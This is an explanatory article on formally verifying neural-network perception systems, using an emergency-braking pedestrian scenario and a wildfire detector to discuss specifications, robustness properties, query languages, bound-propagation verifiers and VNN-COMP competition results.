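# Verifying learned perception systems, and what formal knowledge representation can add

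## What is a learned perception system, and what would it mean to verify one?

A learned perception system is software that turns sensor data into a description of the scene using a model trained on examples. The sensor is often a camera, and the model is usually a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants are set by training. Such systems detect pedestrians for cars that brake automatically, and they estimate how far a taxiing aircraft has strayed from its centre line. People can die when the description is wrong, so engineers would like a mathematical proof that the system does what it should in every case the proof covers, as chip designers already have for parts of their circuits. Producing such proofs is called formal verification. Knowledge representation is an older branch of AI in which researchers write facts and rules about the world in a formal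 language, and some researchers hope that this written knowledge can supply part of what trained networks lack.

### The car, the van and the pedestrian

A car with automatic emergency braking drives down a street at 30 km/h. Its only sensor is a camera behind the windscreen. A van is parked at the right-hand kerb. A woman on the pavement walks in view of the camera for a second or two, passes behind the van, comes out past its front bumper and steps into the road.

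A pedestrian emerging from behind a vehicle is an ordinary but hard case. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) gives it as an example of the conditions that evaluators of pedestrian perception should consider explicitly. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) uses almost the same scene in the CARLA driving simulator. A pedestrian is briefly visible, disappears behind a stationary vehicle, then enters the crossing as the car approaches.

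The US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires pedestrian braking to work at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). A car fails the track test if it touches the mannequin. In the obstructed version, two vehicles stand one behind the other to the right of the car's path, and the mannequin enters from the right, about a metre past the farther one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, calculated that a narrow car would have about 0.35 seconds to identify the mannequin and begin braking, or 0.15 seconds if every tolerance in the test layout went against the car. A camera that takes thirty images a second delivers ten of them in 0.35 seconds. NHTSA confirmed the problem with the tolerances and corrected the layout, but kept the no-contact requirement.

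NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that emergency braking is standard on almost all light vehicles, but that model year 2025 systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency proposes to move the deadline for major manufacturers to meet the mandate from September 2029 to September 2031.

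### One image, from pixels to brakes

The image from the moment before the woman goes behind the van might be 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, with three colour values per pixel, so the network would receive 1.8 million numbers. It returns a short list of boxes, each with a label, four numbers for its position in the image, and a score between 0 and 1. The list might hold a van with a score of 0.97 and a pedestrian with a score of 0.88. Separate software then discards every box that scores below a threshold such as 0.5.

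The braking software needs metres, and the box gives it pixels. For a simple camera the conversion is h = f·H/d: a person of height H at distance d fills h pixels, where f is the focal length of the camera measured in pixels. Halve the distance and the box doubles in height. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) uses this link to decide which pedestrians matter most to an emergency brake. Its simplified braking distance is

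d_AEB = d_s + d_v + ⌈v²/(2μg)⌉ + ⌈v·t_proc⌉

where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, g the acceleration due to gravity and t_proc the processing time; d_s and d_v are two further lengths, and the brackets round up. At 30 km/h, with the cameras that recorded the Cityscapes collection of street images, a pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall. A detector that misses someone taller than that has missed someone inside the braking distance.

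In the first image the woman is on the pavement, outside the car's path, so the controller does not brake. Half a second later the list contains only the van. The list correctly describes what is visible, but the woman is still there, hidden by the van. Then her shoulder and one leg appear past the bumper. The network gives this fragment a pedestrian score of 0.41, the software discards the box, and the controller receives the same list as before. Two images later the score is 0.63 and the car begins to brake. The car travels a little over half a metre during that delay. It then needs about 5 metres to stop, assuming, as the Alliance did, that deceleration builds up at 3 g per second to a peak of 0.9 g.

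*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) represents this kind of system as a loop. A sensor produces an image, the perception network turns the image into an estimated state s_est, a controller turns the estimate into a command, and the physics of the vehicle turns the command into a new true state s, which the sensor captures again. The controller acts on s_est, but whether the vehicle hits anyone depends on s.

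### Where the behaviour comes from

A programmer cannot correct a score of 0.41 for a shoulder and a leg by editing a line of code. The network consists of layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds numbers called biases, and passes the results through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, a layer computes f(Ax + b), where x is the input, A holds the weights, b holds the biases, and f is the simple function.

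Training sets those numbers. People first draw boxes on many thousands of street images and write "pedestrian" or "van" beside them. Engineers treat these labels as ground truth, that is, as standing for the actual state of the scene. The weights start out random. The network processes an image, and a loss function L condenses the difference between its output and the label into a single number. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the direction in which the loss falls, and the training program moves the weight a small step that way:

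w ← w − η·∂L/∂w

with η as the step size. The program repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times, and the engineers then measure the errors on images that they had held back. They have chosen the layers, the loss and the data. Nobody has written down what a pedestrian looks like.

Even tiny networks can be opaque. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two, each with two inputs, three neurons in the middle and one output. The first has only 0, 1 and −1 as weights and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which simplifies to the larger of the two inputs. The second has the same layout but weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Bollig remarks only that it is less clear what this network computes. It seems to approximate the maximum. Thirteen numbers completely determine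 its behaviour, while perception networks can have billions of such numbers, according to Mitra and colleagues.

### What a verifier takes in and gives back

Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a formal specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of a property the system must have. The verifier then tries to prove that the modelled system has this property in every situation the environment model allows.

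The sloppy maximum is small enough to verify by hand. The property to check is that the output always lies within 0.25 of the larger input. The network passes this test for all three outputs above. But when the inputs are −5 and −3, all three middle neurons give zero and the output is 0.07, which is not within 0.25 of −3. One such case, called a counterexample, refutes the property.

If negative inputs never occur in use, the environment model can restrict both inputs to the range from 0 to 10. The property still fails, since the output for 10 and 0 is 10.853, but it becomes provable if it is weakened to "within 0.9". ReLU divides the square of allowed inputs into regions. Inside each region, both the network and the true maximum are linear, so the largest error occurs at a corner of a region. Checking the five corners gives a largest error of 0.853, which proves the weakened property for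 every allowed pair of inputs. Testing individual pairs could not prove this, because there are infinitely many of them.

The same three inputs are much harder to write down for the car. The system model has to contain the network, the braking software and the physics of tyres and brakes. The environment model has to specify where vans and people may be, how they may move, what the light is like, and how all of this becomes pixels. The property that the car never touches a pedestrian is easier to state, at least in words. In temporal logic, which expresses what holds always or eventually, it is G(dist > 0), where G means "at every moment" and dist is the true distance between the car and the woman. Mitra and colleagues give a similar property for a taxiing aircraft, which must stay within a set distance of the centre line, and show that one can also ask for the probability that it ever strays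 further.

Whether the property holds depends heavily on the environment model. If the model allows pedestrians to step out at any distance from the bumper, no car can satisfy the property; NHTSA concedes that some pedestrians enter a car's path too late for detection and braking to prevent the collision. So the model has to set limits, and the proof holds only inside them. A model that caps pedestrian speed at 5 km/h, for example, would exclude some of the simulated pedestrians in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, where a fifth of the people in medium traffic and two fifths in heavy traffic run at 6 km/h.

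A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (for the car, a particular scene and sequence of events that ends in a collision), or no answer. It returns no answer when it runs out of time or memory, or when its approximations are too coarse to decide. A verifier is sound if whatever it declares proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Neither property is worth much alone, since a program that always prints "don't know" is sound and one that always prints "proved" is complete. Engineers who can't have both give up completeness, because a missing answer means more work for them, while a false proof could kill someone. Soundness also applies only to the model, so a sound verifier may correctly prove that a car with perfect brakes stops in time, even though the real car has worn brakes and may not.

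Testing has the opposite strengths. A track test uses the actual car, including its brakes and camera, so it needs no model of either component. Mitra and colleagues write that simulation and field tests can be applied to full-scale systems but do not provide guarantees. The number of different images that a 1,000 by 600 pixel camera could produce has more than four million digits. Most of these images are noise that would never occur on a street, but no one knows how to define the rest exactly, and any test programme samples a vanishingly small share.

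### Facts and rules

The controller in the example forgot the woman as soon as the van hid her. A human driver would not have, and the knowledge that the driver uses is easy to put into a sentence: a pedestrian who is behind a parked vehicle, and does not leave, is still there a moment later. Knowledge representation means writing such facts and rules in a formal language with a defined meaning. In first-order logic the sentence becomes

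∀p ∀v ∀t: Pedestrian(p) ∧ ParkedVehicle(v) ∧ Behind(p, v, t) ∧ ¬Leaves(p, v, t) → Behind(p, v, t+1)

Here ∀ stands for "for every", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", while t counts images.

Automated reasoning uses algorithms to derive consequences, contradictions or explanations from formal statements. If a reasoner has this rule and is given the information that the woman was behind the van in image 40 and has not left since, it derives that she is behind the van in image 41, image 42 and so on. A controller could use that conclusion to slow down before any part of her is visible. If another component reports that nobody is behind the van in image 45, the reasoner finds the contradiction.

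We can inspect everything in the derivation, which we can't do for the 0.41. But the rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses. "Leaves" has to cover every way of leaving, including getting into the van. The network supplies the information that she has not left. If it misses her as she steps out, the reasoner will keep concluding, correctly from the facts it has, that she is behind the van when she is standing in the road.

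Three gaps separate this sketch from a verified emergency brake. First, correct perception has no formal specification. G(dist > 0) describes the car, but nobody has an equally exact statement of when an image contains a pedestrian. Second, existing proof methods work only for small networks or narrow properties. Third, the network learned only from labelled images, which include wrong labels and leave out much of what happens on streets.

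## Why is correct perception so hard to specify?

Some neural networks do have formal specifications. One version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses a network that receives five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and either recommends a turn or reports "clear of conflict". Its designers wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). "Directly ahead" and "approaching" are ranges of the input numbers, so a few inequalities can express this property.

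The network behind the car's windscreen receives 1.8 million numbers, none of which is a distance or an angle to a person. The corresponding specification would be "if there is a pedestrian in the image, report one". Making it formal requires defining, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a definition, which would have to cover people in raincoats, people on crutches at dusk, and a shoulder and a leg next to a van.

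Correct pedestrian detection is hard to specify because the specification would itself be a pedestrian detector. For most software, the specification is simpler than the program. For example, "the output is the input in ascending order" is much shorter than a sorting routine. The difficulty would remain if a programmer wrote the detector by hand in readable code instead of using a neural network, because a verifier would still have nothing to compare the code with. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably no longer need the network. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) encounters the same circularity. Stating that a network found every pedestrian in an image requires knowing where the pedestrians are, and a method that could find them without mistakes would already have solved the problem.

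### Labels in place of a definition

In practice the labelled images serve as the specification. With N of them, the requirement is

f(x₁) = y₁, f(x₂) = y₂, …, f(x_N) = y_N

where f is the network, each x is an image and each y its label. A logical specification has a different form:

∀x ∈ X: Φ(x, f(x))

Here X is the set of all images the system may receive, and Φ is a condition that the output has to meet.

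The labels give the correct answer only for the N labeled images. A program that stores those images with their labels and answers "no pedestrian" to everything else satisfies this specification perfectly. Two networks can agree on all N images and disagree about the woman's shoulder, and the labels can't show that either is wrong. Testing on the held-back images would expose the program that only stores answers, but those images are also a finite list. We can use them to estimate how often the network errs on similar images, which is weaker than a claim about every image.

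A label omits the reason for the answer. If an annotator drew no box around a visible shoulder and leg, perhaps too little of the person was visible to count, or perhaps the annotator overlooked her. A written rule, such as "mark every person who is at least one-fifth visible", would distinguish the two cases. Training does not strictly enforce the labels either, because the loss is usually an average over many images. A network that gets one image in a hundred wrong may still have a very low loss, but a single violation means it fails a logical specification.

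### Small changes to one image

Researchers have therefore looked for properties that they can state without defining a pedestrian. Most of their work concerns local robustness, which Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define as

∀x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → f(x) = f(x′)

Here x is one given image, x′ is any other array of pixel values, and ‖x − x′‖ measures how far apart they are, often by the largest change to any single value. If the values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, each value may change by up to about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps, independently of the others. For numerical outputs, such as a score, Cordeiro and colleagues give a version that lets the output change by at most a small amount δ. Researchers became interested in the property after discovering that changes too slight for people to notice can flip a network's answer. Alberti and colleagues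 say it is popular because it stays well defined for images and text, where writing a functional specification is often impractical or impossible.

A network can be locally robust and still wrong. In the image where the woman's shoulder and leg have appeared, the network gives them a score of 0.41. Suppose a verifier proves that the score stays between 0.38 and 0.44 for every x′ within 0.01 of that image. All of these scores are below the threshold, so the car does not brake. The proof is correct, but the formula only compares the network's outputs with each other, and nothing in it refers to the woman. A network that reports an empty street for every input is locally robust around every image, for any ε.

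Requiring f(x′) = y, where y is the label, instead of f(x′) = f(x) rules out a robust miss if the label is right. But this condition can be checked only around labelled images.

The distance poorly reflects what people mean by a small change. If the woman wears a dark coat in front of a pale wall, moving her one pixel to the side changes the values along her outline by perhaps 0.6, which is sixty times the ε above. At 30 km/h the car advances 28 cm between images, so nearly every edge in view shifts, and a proof around one image does not normally cover the next. A larger ε does not help. If ε is 0.5, the plain grey image in which every value is 0.5 lies within ε of every other image, so a network that is robust around every image would have to give them all the same answer.

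Global robustness, which requires the same answer for any two images within ε of each other, fails in a similar way even when ε is tiny. A series of small changes can turn an image of an empty street into one of a street with a woman in it. The answer must stay the same at each step, so both images must get the same answer. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a version that lets the answer change where the network's confidence is low. A useful network can satisfy this version, but the version relies on the network's confidence being low where the correct answer changes.

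### A stronger fire should not lower the score

Besides robustness, engineers who know how a signal behaves can require that the output respond sensibly to input changes whose meaning they understand. The defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem did this for an airborne wildfire detector, and *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The detector uses two networks. The first searches infrared images for suspicious spots and cuts them out. The second receives each cut-out as a pair of 25-by-25-pixel frames, one earlier and one current, and returns a score. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system raises an alarm. The team verified properties of the second network, which has 92,481 parameters, including both trained and fixed ones. It consists mainly of three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole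 image, and two ordinary layers.

The first property is monotonicity: a stronger fire must not lower the score. Let b be a pair of fire-free frames from a real flight, and t the pattern that a fire adds to the second frame. With α as the intensity of the fire, the property is

∀α ∈ [1, 2]: f(b + αt) ≥ f(b + t)

This is weaker than full monotonicity, because the score may rise and then fall as the fire grows, provided it never drops below its value at α = 1.

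Standard verifiers accept a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. A growing fire brightens the pixels together, but giving each pixel its own range would have let them vary independently. So the team put an extra layer in front of the network. It takes the single number α and computes b + αt, with the fire pattern t as its weights and the background b as its bias. The verifier then checks a network with one input, which ranges from 1 to 2, and one output, which must not fall below a number computed beforehand.

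The second property concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, but the optics spread its light over 5 by 5 pixels, in a pattern that varies slightly between sensors. The detector must give a score of at least τ for every position of the fire within the central pixel, every blur that manufacturing tolerances allow, and every intensity in a set range. The sensor manufacturer supplies a function that computes the blurred pixels, but it contains operations that verifiers do not support. The team therefore trained a small network of 18,521 parameters to approximate the function, checked that its error stayed below the sensor's noise on training and validation data, and placed it in front of the detector. The proofs hold for the detector combined with this network, not with the manufacturer's function, and the team leaves verifying the approximation to future work.

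The team ran the verifier α,β-CROWN once for each background and each property.

| Outcome | Stronger fire | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Counterexample | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
| No answer within the time limit | 0 | 1,251 (62%) |
| Average time for a proof | 237 seconds | 8,014 seconds |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 seconds | 44 seconds |

The paper's set-up description gives the number of blur queries as 1,698, but the outcomes add up to 2,011. Its average of 2,188 seconds over all blur queries can be reproduced only by counting unanswered queries as taking no time. Each unanswered query ran for four hours on a graphics processor, and including that time raises the average to about three hours.

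Any drop in the score counts as a counterexample, even one too small to cancel an alarm, so finding counterexamples for 44% of the backgrounds is less serious than it sounds. The blur counterexamples are more serious because each is a modelled fire that the detector misses. Refaeli and colleagues trace counterexamples to particular backgrounds and fire patterns, and use them to choose new training data. They also note that industrial networks are often larger than this one.

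Neither property specifies what a fire is. Both concern only images that contain a fire, so a network that raised the alarm for every input would satisfy both on every background. The only safeguard against this is recorded data from fire-free flights, which the team used to set τ by measuring how often the network raised false alarms. The team also set the lower end of the intensity range by testing the network, choosing the weakest fire it detected satisfactorily.

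A similar property for the car would be that the pedestrian score must not fall as more of the woman comes out from behind the van. The scores of 0.41 and then 0.63 are consistent with it. This property is harder to write formally than the one for the fire, because a distant fire is a point of light with known optics, and nobody has a short formula for the pixels of a woman walking out from behind a van.

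### A simulator as the definition

A driving simulator does contain such a formula, though a very long one. It takes a description s of the scene (where the van is, where the woman is, the weather) and computes an image g(s). Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed making the simulator part of the specification:

∀s ∈ S: Φ(s, p(g(s)))

where S is the set of all scene descriptions and p is the perception network. The property no longer has to extract the truth from the pixels, because s already contains it. In the simplest version the network must recover the scene to within a tolerance, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε, and engineers can drop parameters that don't matter, such as decoration. A separate component then decides how to drive, so a change in traffic rules would not require a new proof about perception.

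The tolerance alone is not enough, because when the woman is completely behind the van, the simulator produces the same image as it would for a scene without her. No network can tell the two scenes apart from that image. The property has to be limited to people who are visible, and someone has to decide how much of a person must show. The simulator can count her visible pixels, which at least gives us a way to express that decision.

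A proof of this kind covers every image the simulator can generate, including untested ones. Its value on a real street depends on whether the simulated images look like real ones and include enough kinds of situation, and the proof establishes neither. The verifier also needs the simulator in logical form, a translation that Girard-Satabin and colleagues left to future work. Their example uses black-and-white images with obstacles one pixel wide, and the network must give a warning when an obstacle lies in the lower half. The paper describes this experiment but postpones its results to a later version. The example also avoids the original difficulty of defining an obstacle in pixels, because every obstacle in it is a white pixel.

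### Working back from the collision

Engineers can also start from the requirement on the whole car, G(dist > 0), and derive from it what the network must detect and how soon. The car needs about 5 metres to stop and covers 28 cm per image. If the woman steps out 6 metres ahead, the network may miss her in three images in a row but not in four. If she steps out 5.2 metres ahead, it has to report her in the first image. The network from the running example, which reports her two images late, passes in the first case and fails in the second. Mistaking the van for a lorry violates neither requirement.

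This statement is more useful than "detect all pedestrians". It relates the report to the woman's true position (later sections call such a relation a perception contract) without defining a pedestrian in pixels. But the network does not receive her true position as input, so a verifier that has only the network cannot check the requirement without a model of how scenes become images, which again means a simulator or something like it. A car that braked for every shadow would also satisfy G(dist > 0), so a second requirement must limit needless braking, and it too must refer to the true scene.

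### What the query languages can express

Even an engineer with a good property in mind has to write it in a language that a verifier reads. Most verifiers use VNN-LIB, the language of the field's annual competition. Alberti and colleagues show that a specification in its first version amounts to

(a_i ≤ x_i ≤ b_i for every input i) → (c_j ≤ y_j ≤ d_j for every output j)

with optional comparisons between outputs. This fits local robustness and ACAS Xu well. It allows one network at a time, without access to its inner layers. The user also has to turn the property round by hand, because the verifier searches for an input that breaks it. Cordeiro and colleagues found that their one-line robustness formula grew to a couple of thousand lines for small images of handwritten digits. The car's camera would need 3.6 million bounds for a single image.

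*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. It allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs, and conditions on inner layers. With two copies of the wildfire network, for instance, a query can test full monotonicity by searching for any two intensities where the stronger fire gets the lower score. The first version had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a tool interpreted a query correctly. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) provides a formal semantics and checks its consistency with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. It also addresses a known source of unsound results: many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, although computers run it with rounded ones. A query can still allow this, but must now do so explicitly.

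A query in version 2.0 still tests whether some input satisfies a list of conditions built from arithmetic and comparisons, and the conditions may not contain "for every" or "there exists". An engineer can check that a property holds for every input by searching for a counterexample. But a query cannot express "for every street there is a distance at which the network detects the pedestrian", because that statement combines "for every" with "there exists".

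Two further languages let engineers write properties at a higher level. CAISAR, a platform by Alberti and colleagues, accepts properties that involve several networks and whole datasets, and translates them for nine existing tools. If VNN-LIB cannot express a calculation, CAISAR adds it to the network as extra operations, much as the wildfire team did by hand. Verifiers may still fail to prove a property that CAISAR can express. When Alberti and colleagues tried to check whether two networks' outputs always stay within 0.125 of each other, every verifier they used ran out of time.

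Cordeiro and colleagues describe Vehicle, which addresses what they call the embedding gap, the mismatch between the metres and speeds engineers think in and the scaled vectors the network receives. A Vehicle specification includes the conversion between the two, so a proof about the network can become part of a larger proof about the system. But a person must still be able to write that conversion down. For speeds it is simple scaling, but for a pedestrian it would be the missing definition of a pedestrian in terms of the network's input.

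### Which images count

The Vehicle code in Cordeiro and colleagues' paper treats any array of numbers between 0 and 1 as a valid image of a handwritten digit. Almost all such arrays are noise, as are most of the images a car's camera could in principle produce. If a specification covered them all, a verifier could reject a good detector for its output on noise. A specification should cover only the images that can occur in use, which researchers call the data manifold. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, this manifold has no precise mathematical definition in most cases.

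The usual workaround is to define the set of realistic images as every image within a small region around some training image. This makes the labelled collection part of the specification again. The image of the woman's shoulder and leg is in the set only if the collection already contains an almost pixel-for-pixel match.

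## What can be proved about a trained vision network?

A property that fits the query languages may still be too hard to prove. A verifier for neural networks receives a network f, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output, and tries to prove

∀x: P(x) → Q(f(x))

For local robustness around the image of the woman's shoulder and leg, P(x) means that every pixel value lies within 0.01 of its original value, and Q means that the pedestrian score stays between 0.38 and 0.44. A proof of this property would apply to the trained network itself, with all its weights, but it would not show that the score is right.

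### Two cases for every neuron

A ReLU neuron is either on, when it passes its input through unchanged, or off, when it returns zero. If each neuron's state were fixed, every layer would consist only of multiplication and addition, and the whole network would reduce to one linear formula. As long as P and Q are linear inequalities, searching for a counterexample would then mean solving a linear program, which standard software does quickly even with thousands of variables.

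But the pattern of on and off neurons changes with the input, and n neurons have 2ⁿ patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution and every other problem with that property can be translated into it. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

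The problem is in NP because someone who proposes a pattern leaves only a linear program to solve. To see why it is as hard as the others, take the best-known NP-complete problem, which asks whether a logical formula such as (a or not b or c) and (b or c or not d) can be made true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

returns 1 if the first bracket is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron per bracket, the sum of their outputs is the number of false brackets, so the formula has a solution exactly when some input brings the sum to zero. The inputs could also be fractions, which have no logical meaning. Two more neurons per variable exclude them by computing ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP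 2025)*, describe a benchmark of 100 networks that encode logical formulas in a similar way. Each has a single hidden layer, so even shallow networks can be hard.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. When P allows only small changes, many neurons stay on or stay off for every permitted input, and the verifier needs to consider only the undecided ones. The program behind the competition's Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that more neurons are undecided, while the network still computes exactly the same function. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the proof take longer.

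The Reluplex verifier extended the simplex method, a classic procedure for solving linear programs. It treated each neuron's input and output as separate variables and repaired pairs that violated the ReLU rule, splitting into on and off cases only when repairs kept failing. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original running times for the ACAS Xu properties ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

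These results apply to networks that process each input independently. A network that needs to keep track of the woman while the van hides her might be recurrent, meaning that it feeds part of its output back in with the next image. Bollig shows that even the basic question of whether a recurrent network accepts at least one input sequence is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. A verifier can avoid this problem by limiting the sequence to, say, ten images and treating the network's ten runs as one larger network.

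### Bounds in place of cases

Current verifiers first try to prove the property without checking each case separately. They compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output, and if the whole range satisfies Q, the property holds.

Take a network with two inputs, where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6)
y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

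The property is that y is always positive. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, so h₁ does too, and h₂ similarly lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, and the upper bound is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. This range includes negative numbers, so the method cannot show whether y is always positive.

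It fails because it combines values that never occur together. For h₁ to be 0, both inputs must be 0.5, and then h₂ is 0.4. For h₂ to be 0.6, the inputs must be 0.7 and 0.5, and then h₁ is 0.2. Intervals don't capture this connection between h₁ and h₂, and in a deep network the imprecision accumulates from layer to layer.

Linear bound propagation keeps the connection by storing formulas in terms of the inputs. Both neurons are on throughout the permitted range, so

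y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.6) + 0.5 = 1.1 − 2x₂

Since x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, y lies between 0.1 and 0.5, which proves the property.

Now let x₁ go down to 0.4. The difference z = x₁ − x₂ then ranges from −0.1 to 0.4, so h₁ is on for some inputs and off for others, while h₂ is still always on. No single linear formula equals h₁ any more, but two lines can enclose it:

αz ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.8z + 0.08

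The upper line joins the values of ReLU at the two ends of the range. The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, and substituting this line gives a lower bound on y of −0.1 + 0.2α. The proof fails with α = 0, where the bound is −0.1, but succeeds with α = 1, where it is 0.1. A network with thousands of undecided neurons has thousands of such slopes. The verifier that the wildfire team used, α,β-CROWN, adjusts all of these slopes (the α in its name) by following the gradient of the final bound.

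Suppose the property also requires y to stay below 0.55. This needs the upper line, which gives

y ≤ 1.18 − 0.2x₁ − 1.8x₂

and therefore a bound of 0.56. The true maximum is 0.5, so the property holds, but the approximation is slightly too coarse to show it. The verifier now branches, which means that it treats the two cases of h₁ separately. If h₁ is on, y = 1.1 − 2x₂, which is at most 0.5. If h₁ is off, y = 1.1 − x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.4. Both are below 0.55, and together they cover every input, which completes the proof.

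Branch and bound repeats these steps. The verifier computes bounds, and if they don't settle the question, it picks an undecided neuron, splits the problem in two and computes bounds for each half. It stops splitting a part once the bounds for that part are sufficient. At worst the number of parts doubles with every neuron, so splitting on twenty neurons can produce about a million parts. Each split also adds information, such as x₁ ≥ x₂ in the first case above, and the β in α,β-CROWN stands for the method that uses this information when computing bounds. For ReLU networks the procedure is complete, because the problem is linear once every neuron is decided.

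The order of the splits strongly affects the number of parts. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, 2026) presents a method for choosing which neuron to split next, and α,β-CROWN and another verifier, Marabou, now include it. Verifiers can instead split the range of an input. That works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but halving the range of one pixel value among 1.8 million hardly tightens the bounds.

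### What the competition measures

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in the annual VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. The organisers ran the tools on rented computers of equal cost. There were 16 benchmarks in the regular track, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 in the extended track, which had fewer votes. Each benchmark is a set of instances, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, no answer earned none, and an incorrect answer lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100.

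| Tool | Regular-track score, 2025 | Instances solved, 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 12 |

A tool that solves three instances of a benchmark gets the full 100 if every other tool solves two, so α,β-CROWN's winning score, about 98% of the maximum of 1,600, doesn't mean that it solved 98% of the instances. The rescaling also explains how NNV, which ran on 15 benchmarks, finished ahead of nnenum, which ran on 11 but solved far more instances. Kaulen and colleagues report the number of solved instances only for the regular track as a whole, so the totals do not show what share of the image problems any tool solved.

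*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on images. One of the new benchmarks uses classifiers trained to be robust and easy to verify. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Four of the networks sort 32-by-32-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

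One of these four classifies 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0%, the verifier also proved that the answer stays correct when every colour value may change by up to 2 of its 255 steps. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6%, which leaves about 11% where the network is right but a change this small can make it wrong. A wider version of the network is slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proved share falls to 60.3% and the timeouts rise to 14.3%. The networks trained for changes of up to 8 steps classify only about 57% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness to changes of that size for about 35%. Across all six networks, the unanswered queries alone took the equivalent of 35 days on one machine.

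In July 2026 eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers prepared 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, and a new tool, Vibecheck, came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. SuperSimple came ninth of the 13 tools, although it never branches. It searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with adjusted ones. Its rank partly reflects coverage, because it ran on every benchmark, while nnenum, for example, ran on 12. SuperSimple's developer built it partly to show which benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish good verifiers from simple ones.

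### How the networks compare with a car's

The networks in the vision benchmarks are much smaller than the one behind the car's windscreen. VNN-COMP includes two vision transformers, a type of network that divides an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. They have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because computing the relations between patches involves multiplication and exponentials, which are harder to enclose between lines than ReLU.

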